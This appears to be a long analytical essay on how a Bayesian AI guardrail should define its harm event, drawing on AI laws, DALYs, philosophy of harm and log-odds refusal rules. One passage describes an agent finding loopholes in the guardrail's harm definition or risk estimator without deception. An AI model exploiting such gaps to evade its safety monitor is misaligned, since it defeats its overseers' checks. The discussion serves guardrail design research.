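Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult question. They say that an H that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Optimization pressure here means an intensive search for outcomes that satisfy H's wording but defeat its purpose. In their view, though, H "does not need to be perfect" for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

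There is a good argument for this reply. If a developer rewards a system for avoiding H, and H fails to capture what the developer meant, training will favour any behaviour that exploits the difference. The predictor is instead trained to approximate the posterior, which does not depend on H, so a badly chosen H does not make training favour distorted forecasts. A company can also change H and keep using the same predictor, as it can with a misuse classifier that takes a written policy as an input.

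The claim that H affects *only* the guardrail and the analysis is a little too strong, because Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to be about how releasing an answer would change the probability of H. With unlimited computing power this would make no difference, because the correct answers are the same whichever questions the predictor is trained on. A real predictor has limited capacity and will probably be more accurate on subjects where it has had more training. One trained with H as "someone dies" might forecast deaths well and addiction poorly, and a company that later redefined H to include addiction might have to train it further. This influence is much weaker than that of a label, since it affects how accurate the predictor is on a subject, not which answer counts as correct.

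A bigger problem is that the guardrail, the part of the system that refuses, depends on how H is defined. It withholds an answer only when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of H by a set amount. Suppose H is "someone dies", and the predictor gives a 90 percent chance that an answer will leave the user with a broken arm but no chance that anyone will die. The guardrail releases the answer. Even if the forecast is accurate, the user will probably be hurt, because someone chose a definition of H that leaves out nonfatal injuries.

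The tolerance for an imperfect H makes more sense given the harms the theorem is meant for. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to events that could hardly happen by chance, because they would take many coordinated errors. In their mental-health example, the harm occurs only if a guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical chatbot replies for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem does not assume independence. If the designer should have written 90 users instead of 100, the same arithmetic gives 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, which is also negligible.

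A question about painkillers is very different, because one answer to one person can cause the harm, and the cause may be an honest mistake based on poor data. The paper excludes such mistakes from its scope, along with deliberate misuse by people. Everyday refusals of this kind lack the enormous margin that could absorb an error in H. In the table, raising the weight of a minor injury from 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to reverse the decision.

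Optimization pressure also returns when the guardrail checks another AI. Nothing pushes the predictor to look for gaps in H, but an agent trained to maximize a company's profits might find them without any deception, because the guardrail lets through profitable actions that H does not cover. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on top of the predictor for later work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists a related open problem: the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Improving the estimator would close those loopholes, but even perfect estimates would leave the gaps in H.

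### Is the true theory among those considered?

Both papers assume that the true theory is among those the system considers, with a prior above zero. Researchers call this realizability, or say that the prior contains a "grain of truth". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* illustrates it with a committee of wise people who each have a different theory, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the true risk, but this no longer holds if every member's theory is wrong.

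When the condition holds and the cases are independent, the posterior eventually puts almost all its weight on the true theory. An example in the paper's appendix shows what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only available theories are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 60 percent and 40 percent. Each head then multiplies the odds on the heads theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads would be quite ordinary, and it would put the odds at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of a false theory. With more flips, the odds will at some point favour the opposite theory just as strongly, and they will keep swinging between the two forever.

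The paper's fallback is that the posterior will settle on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. But the closest theory is the one that best predicts all the data, and harm may be a tiny part of the data. Suppose that after a certain kind of answer, 2 percent of users die and 50 percent ask a follow-up question. Theory A predicts that 0.2 percent will die and gets the follow-up questions right. Theory B gets the deaths right but predicts that only 35 percent will ask a follow-up question. If the two events are independent, A is closer by the paper's measure, and after 5,000 cases the posterior would almost certainly favour it overwhelmingly. A system that blocks answers when the predicted risk of death is above 1 percent would then keep releasing this kind of answer, which kills 2 percent of users.

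Several researchers doubt that realizability, the assumption that one of a model's hypotheses describes the world exactly, can hold outside a toy problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, said in an AXRP podcast interview (2021) that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes this, even though the real world is far more complex than any model could capture. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy added that Bayesian methods generally give guarantees only for environments that match something in the prior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) lists realizability among the problems facing any agent that is part of the world it models, since such an agent would have to fit a model of itself inside its model of everything else.

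Bengio and colleagues reply that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. A correct theory is therefore plausibly among them. But their prior favours short theories, so one that needs a million more bits than its rivals starts with almost no weight, and the guarantees in the 2024 work weaken as the true theory's prior shrinks. A real system would also only approximate the posterior, without weighing every theory. One of Bengio's co-authors on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* anticipated the objection that the hard part is building such a predictor and getting its harm estimates out. The co-author agreed, and thought Bengio probably would too.

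Another response is to add new theories when people think of them, as scientists do. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that one published scheme for doing this loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's forecasts will converge on the truth. The paper proposes a modified scheme that keeps a version of that guarantee.

A designer can satisfy the condition for the harm variable alone by stipulating its definition. If H is "the user dies within a month", every theory that predicts deaths also predicts H, and all of them agree on which outcomes count. The system could still be badly wrong about how many users die, but not about whether a death counts, because the designer has settled that.

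If "harm" is undefined, the system's theories would have to include the correct account of which outcomes are harmful, and there may not be one. Bengio and colleagues note that some philosophers think contested moral claims are neither true nor false. On that view, no theory could be correct about a disputed case of harm, however many the system considered.

Even if a correct account of harm exists, data about outcomes may never identify it. Suppose two theories both give the outcome probabilities in the table, but one counts only deaths as harm and the other also counts minor injuries. Because they predict the same events, no record of what happened to users can change their relative weights from those in the prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a similar pair, in which one theory sets H to 1 when harm has occurred and the other when someone has recorded that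 it occurred. As long as the recording works properly, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

If the prior gives equal weight to the two theories about injuries, the averaged harm estimate is 0.0175, and a system with a threshold of 0.01 refuses. If the prior gives 90 percent to the theory that counts only deaths, the estimate is 0.0075, and the same system answers. Another million medical records would not shift those weights, although evidence about how people use the word "harm" might.

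## Can harm be defined so that facts alone settle whether it happened?

To avoid arguments about the word "harm", a designer can leave it out of H. H could instead use a descriptive predicate, such as "at least 50 people die", whose truth people can check without making a further value judgment. An evaluative predicate, such as "someone is degraded", takes a value judgment to apply, so two people can agree on everything that happened in a recording and still disagree about whether anyone was degraded. If a designer could restate every harm that matters as a descriptive predicate, facts alone would settle whether harm had occurred. Legislators and AI companies have already written several predicates that are close to descriptive, though for planning and reporting rather than for guardrails.

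### Deaths and dollars

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. The text, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over a billion dollars in property damage and losses. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

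The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a different threshold. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, quotes its definition of "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least a billion dollars of "damages to rights in money or property". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, signed in March 2026, repealed that bill's article and adopted California's wording.

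OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The table applies the three definitions to four imaginary events. In the first three, an attacker makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model, and property damage is small. In the fourth, a model carries out a cyberattack on its own.

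| Event | SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | RAISE bill of 2025 | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent kills 70 people | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Nerve agent kills 400 people | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Nerve agent kills 5,000 people | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Cyberattack costs firms $300 billion in lost business but damages no property | Probably does not count | Debatable | Counts |

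California's bill also started with a threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law covers an attack that kills 70 people, and legislators didn't need to learn anything new about nerve agents to lower the threshold.

The number legislators choose may depend on its legal consequences. New York's 2025 bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The 2026 version defines catastrophe more broadly but has no such ban, and mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. Legislators can more easily accept a broad definition when it triggers publishing and reporting duties than when it keeps a product off the market.

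OpenAI uses two thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property losses from one incident. It also says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. According to a footnote in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chose a high bar there so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The thresholds differ because the documents serve different purposes, not because either is mistaken about a fact. The higher bar may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

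Each definition also has one threshold for casualties and another for financial damage. In California's law, about 50 people dead or badly hurt count the same as a billion dollars of damage, or $20 million per person. The figure was $10 million in New York's 2025 bill. It is around $100 million in OpenAI's framework, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion. A guardrail that used one of these definitions as H would treat reaching either threshold as equally bad, even though a legal threshold isn't a price and the drafters probably never did this division.

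### Applying a definition and choosing one

The claim that people can apply such predicates without making value judgments is easy to confuse with the claim that they can choose the predicates without making value judgments.

Once harm is defined, applying the definition requires almost no value judgment. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that someone can count an animal's red blood cells and report that it is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad. Likewise, coroners who disagree about almost everything else will get the same number when they count the dead after an attack. Even errors are easy to catch by comparing texts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the law's threshold as 50 or more people, whereas the law requires more than 50, so an attack that killed exactly 50 people would count under the summary but not under the law.

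Other words in these definitions take more judgment to apply. SB 53's definitions don't include "serious injury", and lawyers could argue about whether a model "materially" contributed to a death or whether human oversight was "meaningful". A guardrail's designer could replace "serious injury" with "an injury that keeps someone in hospital overnight". That would settle most disputes over individual cases, but only because the designer had already decided that a broken wrist doesn't count.

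The claim about choosing a definition is much harder to defend. SB 53 excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, so 60 deaths in a lawful federal operation would not count, while 60 deaths in a criminal attack might. A fall in share prices, however large, doesn't count as a loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident, so 60 deaths that each followed a separate conversation with a chatbot wouldn't count either. There are reasons for each of these rules, but they could not have been derived from a study of deaths.

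The same law sets a far lower threshold for reporting. A developer must file a report if it loses control of a model and one person suffers a bodily injury. The law also requires annual recommendations on updating its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" to keep up with technology and science. This requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", which makes some sense, because technical progress can make the definition of a powerful model out of date but can't show that 50 deaths was the wrong threshold.

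In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as a claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can use surveys to test whether long commutes reduce well-being, but first they have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or something else, and that is partly a decision about what makes a life go well. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova distinguishes this from inductive risk, which concerns how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim. A mixed claim would contain a value judgment even if the evidence were perfect.

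By this definition, "there is a 2 percent chance that this answer will lead to more than 50 deaths" isn't a mixed claim, at least if nobody disputes what a death is. Replacing "more than 50 deaths" with "a catastrophe" makes it mixed, even if the system's manual defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths. A guardrail that reported only the forecast of deaths would avoid mixed claims in its forecasts, which is an advantage over a label. The decision to refuse on the basis of deaths and ignore, say, permanent injuries would still involve a value judgment.

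Alexandrova argues against removing mixed claims from science, because people want to know about well-being and health, not just about value-free variables. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she instead proposes that researchers make the value judgments openly, include the people concerned, and pay attention to conflicts between values. On this view, a science of well-being can be legitimate without finding the true theory of well-being.

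Alexandrova's standard suits a guardrail well because H is written down where people can object to it. New York's legislators voted publicly on the new wording, which passed the state senate 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). OpenAI published its definition too, but the company chose the number itself. An open process can still produce more than one answer, as it did when New York's legislature set two thresholds within about a year. The public can use the standard to check whether the people affected had a say in H, but two companies that both met it could still refuse different requests.

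### Counting lost years of healthy life

Deaths are easy to count, but most harm isn't fatal, and a designer who wants to include injuries and illness needs a way to add them up. Health researchers' best-known measure for this is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization introduced in the early 1990s to compare the damage done by different diseases. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

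In its simplest form, the calculation is

DALYs = (deaths × years of life each person had left) + (cases × disability weight × years each case lasts)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a 30-year-old who would have lived to 80 dies of an overdose, and another user survives one but has liver damage for ten years. If the damage has a weight of 0.2, the death adds 50 DALYs and the injury adds 2. A world model could forecast the total DALYs for any answer, and the guardrail could refuse when the forecast was too high. Like the 0.3 that one imaginary designer gave to a minor injury in the previous section's table, the disability weight rates how bad an injury is, but it comes from surveys of many people.

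The original version of the measure made two further adjustments. It discounted future years at 3 percent a year, so a healthy year about 23 years from now counted for half as much as one today. It also weighted each year of life by the person's age, using the formula

weight at age x = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

This gives a year of life at age 25 a weight of about 1.5, and a year at age 5 or 70 a weight of about 0.7. The researchers reasoned that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life, so others suffer more when those adults fall ill. Critics objected that a year of life should count the same whoever lives it.

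The choice of adjustments can change which of two events counts as worse, even when the facts about the deaths stay the same. Suppose one accident kills four newborns, another kills six 30-year-olds, and all of them would otherwise have lived to 80. Without adjustments, the newborns lose 320 years and the adults lose 300, so the first accident is worse. With both adjustments, each newborn's death counts for about 33 DALYs and each adult's for nearly 30. The totals become 132 and 177, so the second accident is worse.

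The Global Burden of Disease study, the international project that publishes these figures, dropped both adjustments in its 2010 round, published in 2012. It had originally estimated the world's total for 1990 at about 1.4 billion DALYs. The 2010 round raised the estimate for that same year to about 2.5 billion. Better data and a longer standard lifespan account for some of the increase, but much of it came from counting future years at full weight.

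Disability weights have also changed. For the original study, small groups of health professionals compared the value of helping different groups of people. They had to say, for example, how many blind people would need to gain a year of life before they would choose that over an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. For the 2010 round, about 30,000 members of the public in several countries and online read short descriptions of two people and picked the healthier one. Statisticians then turned the answers into weights.

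The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. For 10,000 people who are blind for a year, the estimated loss dropped from 6,000 DALYs to 2,000, although nothing about being blind had changed. Part of the reason is that the questions were about different things, since a person can consider blindness a terrible misfortune and still think of a blind person as fairly healthy. The wording of the descriptions also affects the weights. Complete hearing loss had a weight of about 0.03 in the 2010 round, but about 0.2 in the next round, when the researchers described its effects on everyday communication and relationships more fully.

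These surveys establish facts about how people answered particular questions. A new survey could show that the old figures misreported public opinion, which makes survey-based weights clearly better than weights a designer makes up alone. But researchers still had to decide whether to ask doctors or the public, whether to ask about health or about misfortune, and how to describe each condition. After that, a statistician in another country could apply the weights mechanically. People who use the DALY can therefore treat it almost as a descriptive predicate, but its designers had to make choices that facts alone don't settle.

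DALYs can still be useful for a guardrail. Counting only deaths amounts to giving every injury a disability weight of 0, which hardly anyone would defend. The DALY's weights are at least public, and people have argued about them, changed them and recalculated the results. If a misuse classifier treated blindness as three times as bad as it should, its developers would have no similar number to correct.

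### Words like "cruel" and "degrading"

DALYs measure lost health, but the policies behind trained refusals and misuse classifiers also cover insults, harassment and humiliation, which can occur without anyone becoming ill. Philosophers call concepts like these thick, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. "Brutal" is a thick concept because it both describes an act and condemns it, whereas "wrong" is thin because it tells us almost nothing about what happened.

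Williams called these concepts "world-guided" and "action-guiding" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). They are world-guided because facts determine whether they apply, so a person can be mistaken in calling a gentle act brutal. They are action-guiding because they usually give someone a reason to do something, such as stop. A designer who wants a descriptive predicate for "degrading" would have to separate the word's description from its condemnation.

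The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought this was possible. In 1952 he distinguished words that are mainly evaluative, such as "good", from words whose evaluative meaning is secondary, such as "tidy". A teenager who despises tidiness can still sort tidy rooms from untidy ones, because the word has a firm descriptive meaning. If "degrading" works the same way, a designer can find out which features of a message make people call it degrading and give a predictor the list as H.

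Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, argued in 2002 that "cruel" can't be divided like this. The description "causing great suffering" includes surgeons who operated before there were anaesthetics, though they weren't usually cruel. It also misses people who are extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain, for example by leading a talented young person into debauchery in order to ruin their future. A designer can amend the description to handle both cases, but Putnam thought that nobody could complete it without using "cruel" or a synonym. A person who saw nothing wrong with cruelty wouldn't know how to extend the description to a new case.

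Hare's view fits "tidy", which is already close to a description, better than it fits "degrading". "Degrading" looks more like Putnam's case, since the same joke about someone's weight can be affectionate between old friends and humiliating from a manager in a meeting. A longer list of features, including who is speaking, who is listening and how they get on, would handle many of these cases. Philosophers still disagree about whether any finite list would handle all of them, but a guardrail only needs a list that is good enough, so Putnam's argument doesn't rule one out. It does suggest that the designer will have to keep adding to the list and consult their own sense of what is degrading each time.

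We can also make the predicate descriptive by defining it in terms of people's judgments. H could be "at least seven out of ten adults chosen at random in Canada would call this reply degrading". This is true or false, a predictor can give it a probability, and a survey company could check it for a few hundred dollars. Bengio and colleagues do something similar when they record moral statements in the training data as communication acts.

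A predicate about a panel makes the forecast testable, but it also makes the forecast depend on raters again. Someone has to choose a panel of Canadians rather than Indonesians, adults in general rather than the people the joke is about, and a threshold of seven objectors rather than three. If one person in five objects to jokes about foreign accents, as in the earlier example, a typical panel of ten will have two objectors and will almost never have seven or more. The system would therefore release every such joke, just as a classifier trained on majority votes would. The predicate's advantage over those votes is that the threshold is visible, so anyone can ask the company to lower it.

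### Harms that survive counting

A death count captures almost everything that is bad about mass death, and hardly anyone who fears a nerve agent attack would object to that measure. People disagree about where to set the threshold but rarely about whether more deaths are worse, and a forecast of 5,000 deaths will lead to a refusal under every definition in the table. For this kind of harm, a descriptive predicate removes nearly all of the judgment that a rater would otherwise make about each request.

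Such a predicate is of little use for ordinary requests, however. An answer to the painkiller question could lead to one death, but not to 50 at once. A guardrail that used SB 53's definition as H would therefore always allow that answer, along with help in stalking a former partner or humiliating a classmate. Lowering the threshold to one death would cover the painkiller question, but not the humiliation.

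Counting works reasonably well for privacy. The predicate "The answer reveals a private person's home address without their permission" captures much of what people fear, and most cases would be easy to decide. But it would also cover a neighbour who gives a courier directions, and it would miss a system that worked out from a woman's shopping that she was pregnant and told her father. A designer could add medical facts, sexual orientation and immigration status to the predicate. Each addition would make H more useful, but somebody has to decide which facts a person is entitled to keep private.

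Harassment is harder to define by facts alone. A designer might choose "the person receives more than ten unwanted messages in a day". That definition could include a school that sends a dozen texts about a snow closure, but it would exclude a man who sends his former wife one photograph of her front door every morning. The number of messages has some bearing on harassment, but people call messages harassment mainly because of what they mean to the recipient. Counting visits to the police instead would introduce the problems of using records as a proxy.

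Manipulation may lose the most meaning when harms are defined by facts alone. A company can measure how often users change their minds after talking to a chatbot, but a good argument changes minds too. A user who gives up smoking after reading the evidence and a user who gives up a friendship after weeks of flattery have both been influenced, but people call only the second case manipulation. The difference is whether the chatbot gave the user good reasons or got around their judgment, and telling these apart requires a view about what counts as a good reason. A panel could vote on each conversation, though a skilfully manipulated user will often report that nothing was wrong.

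OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some evidence of the difficulty. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including in influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls the company's approach to manipulation exploratory. Problems with measurement may not be the only reason for the missing tiers, because OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than testing beforehand.

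The Preparedness Framework shows how a harm that doesn't fit the chosen units can be left out. Its list of closely tracked risks includes only capabilities that OpenAI can measure and that could cause severe harm as the framework defines it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, explaining that its risks did not fit the criteria, and now deals with it through other policies. An AI system that swung a national election by deceiving voters might not kill anyone or cost any particular sum of money, so a predictor whose H counted only deaths and dollars could forecast the whole campaign correctly and still put the chance of harm near zero.

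## Does it matter what the harm is compared with?

Harming someone usually means making them worse off, so the amount of harm depends on the baseline, which is the situation the outcome is compared with. Two people can agree on everything that will follow from an answer, and on how bad each outcome is, and still disagree about how much harm the answer does if they use different baselines.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease that kills half of them if nobody treats it. Treatment A saves 30 of the 50 who would have died and hurts nobody. Treatment B saves all 50, but it kills 20 patients who would have recovered without treatment.

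| Number of patients | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Live | Live | Live |
| 20 | Live | Live | Die |
| 30 | Die | Live | Live |
| 20 | Die | Die | Live |
| **Survivors out of 100** | **50** | **80** | **80** |

A perfect forecast would give the same number of deaths for both treatments, but many people would still say that B harmed 20 patients and A harmed none.

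### What would have happened otherwise

The most widely held philosophical definition of harm is that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, because it compares what happened with something that didn't. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. They replaced "without it" with a default action that somebody has to specify, such as a placebo when the question is about a drug, or standard clinical practice when it is about a negligent doctor. In its simplest form, the harm to one person is

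harm = max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

and the expected harm of an action is the average of this over everything that might happen. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, A does no harm and B does 20 units of it. The "max" stops the 50 patients whom B saves from cancelling out the 20 whom it kills.

Reversing the subtraction in the harm formula gives the benefit, which is 30 for A and 50 for B. Benefit minus harm is 30 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the overall change in expected well-being, so knowing only the overall change isn't enough to work out the harm.

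A researcher who runs a randomised trial is in that position. The trial might show that 50 in 100 untreated patients survive and 80 in 100 treated patients do, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Anyone the treatment killed must be among the 20 in 100 who died after taking it, so it killed at most 20 in 100. It could also have killed none, since all 20 might have died anyway. A larger trial would measure the two survival rates more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range between 0 and 20.

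A predictor trained on such trials would have the same difficulty. The results fit both possibilities equally well, so its estimate would depend on its prior, as with the earlier pair of theories about whether minor injuries count as harm. Here, though, other evidence could settle the question, because how many patients the drug kills is a matter of fact. If a genetic test picked out the 20 patients whom B kills, then in a trial on people with that gene, everyone left untreated would survive and everyone given the drug would die.

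It is less obvious that the difference should affect anyone's choice. A patient who doesn't know which group they belong to has an 80 percent chance of survival with either treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe a recent debate about this in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat whenever the average effect is positive, and both treatments pass. Mueller and Pearl want to give harm extra weight, and seem to favour treating only when

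benefit > (1 + λ) × harm

where λ expresses how much worse it is to harm than to fail to help. Treatment A passes whatever λ is. B passes only if λ is below 1.5, so a doctor who considers killing one patient three times as bad as failing to save one would reject it.

The extra weight can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a zero dose as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 percent and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2 percent. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how an individual patient would have responded to a different dose, which trial data alone can't confirm.

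### A death with two causes

The philosopher Ben Bradley gives a case that poses a problem for the counterfactual account. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. On the simple counterfactual account, then, the heart attack did him no harm.

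Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that avoids this conclusion. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up worse off than a default level of well-being.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we imagine that the event didn't happen. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him as long as the default is being alive.

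A chatbot can easily be in the position of the heart attack. Suppose a man asks it what dose is lethal, gets the figure and dies. If it had refused, he would have found the same figure on a website a minute later. On the simple counterfactual account the answer did no harm, but on the causal account it did, because he got the figure from the chatbot. The counterfactual verdict is especially hard to accept if the man's second choice was another chatbot. Each company could truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, although he would have lived if both had refused.

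Richens and colleagues reply with a version of the problem in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. If they count only the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and leave out its effect on Eve, Alice harms Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that somebody has to choose which causal routes to count, and could choose the ones that give the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the causal definition classes some harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except for simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that it is hard to compute in general, but expect most practical cases to be small enough.

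The two accounts also part on the treatments, because the causal account considers every available alternative and not just one default. Treatment A fails to save 20 patients, all of whom would have lived on B. If both treatments are available and the default is survival, the causal account makes the harm 20 for A as well as for B. The counterfactual formula gives different totals too if somebody changes the default action:

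| Default action | Harm from no treatment | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment A | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment B | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Every figure in this table comes from the same four groups of patients. In the follow-up paper, Beckers and colleagues criticise the use of no treatment as the default (the top row), a choice Richens and colleagues made in a similar example. With that default, a hospital that treats nobody counts as causing no harm, even though half its patients die of a disease it could have treated.

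### Can any definition succeed?

Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. His other main objection to the counterfactual account is that it can count withholding a gift as harm. In his example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, but most people would say that Batman merely failed to do something nice.

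Philosophers disagree on the answer. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) defends the counterfactual account against both objections, but *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that neither that account nor the causal one is probably true.

Beckers and colleagues reply to Bradley that the default level of well-being can settle whether Batman harmed Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. If Robin had no reason to expect any, the default is to have none, and Batman did no harm. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set at the start of every season, the default includes the clubs, and Batman did harm him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the waiter loses the same amount in both places. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that people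 who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to the default.

This is a good reply to the claim that the examples can't be handled consistently, but it builds the disputed judgment into the default. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, one of Bradley's own requirements is that a definition of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. A default based on what people are entitled to expect doesn't quite break that rule, but it requires a view about what people owe each other.

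A guardrail designer can accept Bradley's conclusion more easily than a moral philosopher can, because the designer doesn't need a definition of harm that fits every intuition about Batman. The designer can follow Bradley's advice and replace the word "harm" with a stated event and a stated comparison. Bengio and colleagues do roughly this in their 2026 paper, where they use the designer's event H and compare releasing an answer with withholding it.

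A rater who labels an answer "harmful" must also be comparing it with something, but the label doesn't record what. An outsider can't recover the comparison by watching the finished model either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that nobody can infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how harmful the system believes its decisions to be.

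### Releasing an answer or withholding it

The guardrail that Bengio and his co-authors described in 2024 used only the probability of H after an action, with no baseline. Suppose H is "the patient dies within a month", and the daughter of a man in a hospice asks a chatbot about the side effects of morphine. Her father will probably die within the month whatever the chatbot tells her, so the 2024 guardrail would block the answer. The 2026 rule would allow it, because the answer hardly changes his chance of dying within the month.

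The newer rule measures the change in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail calculates

rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold that the designer has set. The table applies this to three imaginary answers. The last column shows how many more times H would happen if the system gave such an answer in 100,000 separate conversations.

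| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Extra cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.18 | 200 |
| 50% | 54.6% | 0.18 | about 4,600 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.69 | 1 |

The rule treats the first two answers alike, although the second adds 23 times as much probability as the first. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would release both and block the third, which causes one extra case.

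This makes sense if H is a catastrophe. Few people would dismiss an answer that doubled the chance of an engineered pandemic, even if the chance only rose from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. For harms that affect one person at a time, such as injuries, the added probability is a better guide because it is proportional to the number of people hurt. The designer can calculate both measures from the same two forecasts, but has to choose which to use.

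The log-odds of an impossible event are minus infinity, so Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small fixed number, ε, to ε before taking the logarithm. The choice of ε can change what the system refuses, even though ε seems to be there only to keep the log-odds finite. Suppose H is impossible if the system withholds an answer and has a 1 in 100,000 chance if the system releases it. If ε is 1 in 1,000,000, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of H by about 2.3, and the system would withhold it under most thresholds. If ε is 1 in 10,000, both probabilities become 1 in 10,000 and the rise is zero.

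The rule has a baseline, but it doesn't measure counterfactual harm. If H is "the patient dies", advice to take A and advice to take B each lower the probability of H from 50 to 20 percent, so the guardrail releases both. It compares total deaths, as Dawid and Senn recommend, so the calculation doesn't show that B kills 20 of every 100 patients. The designer could change H to "a patient dies who would have lived without this advice", but the predictor would then need the number of such deaths, which a trial can only place between 0 and 20 per 100 patients.

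The baseline also moves during a long conversation, because the guardrail can take into account what the system has already released. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the probability of H goes from 1 percent to about 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also compare the whole deployment with a system that never answers. They say that designers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable, since passing each answer separately doesn't guarantee it.

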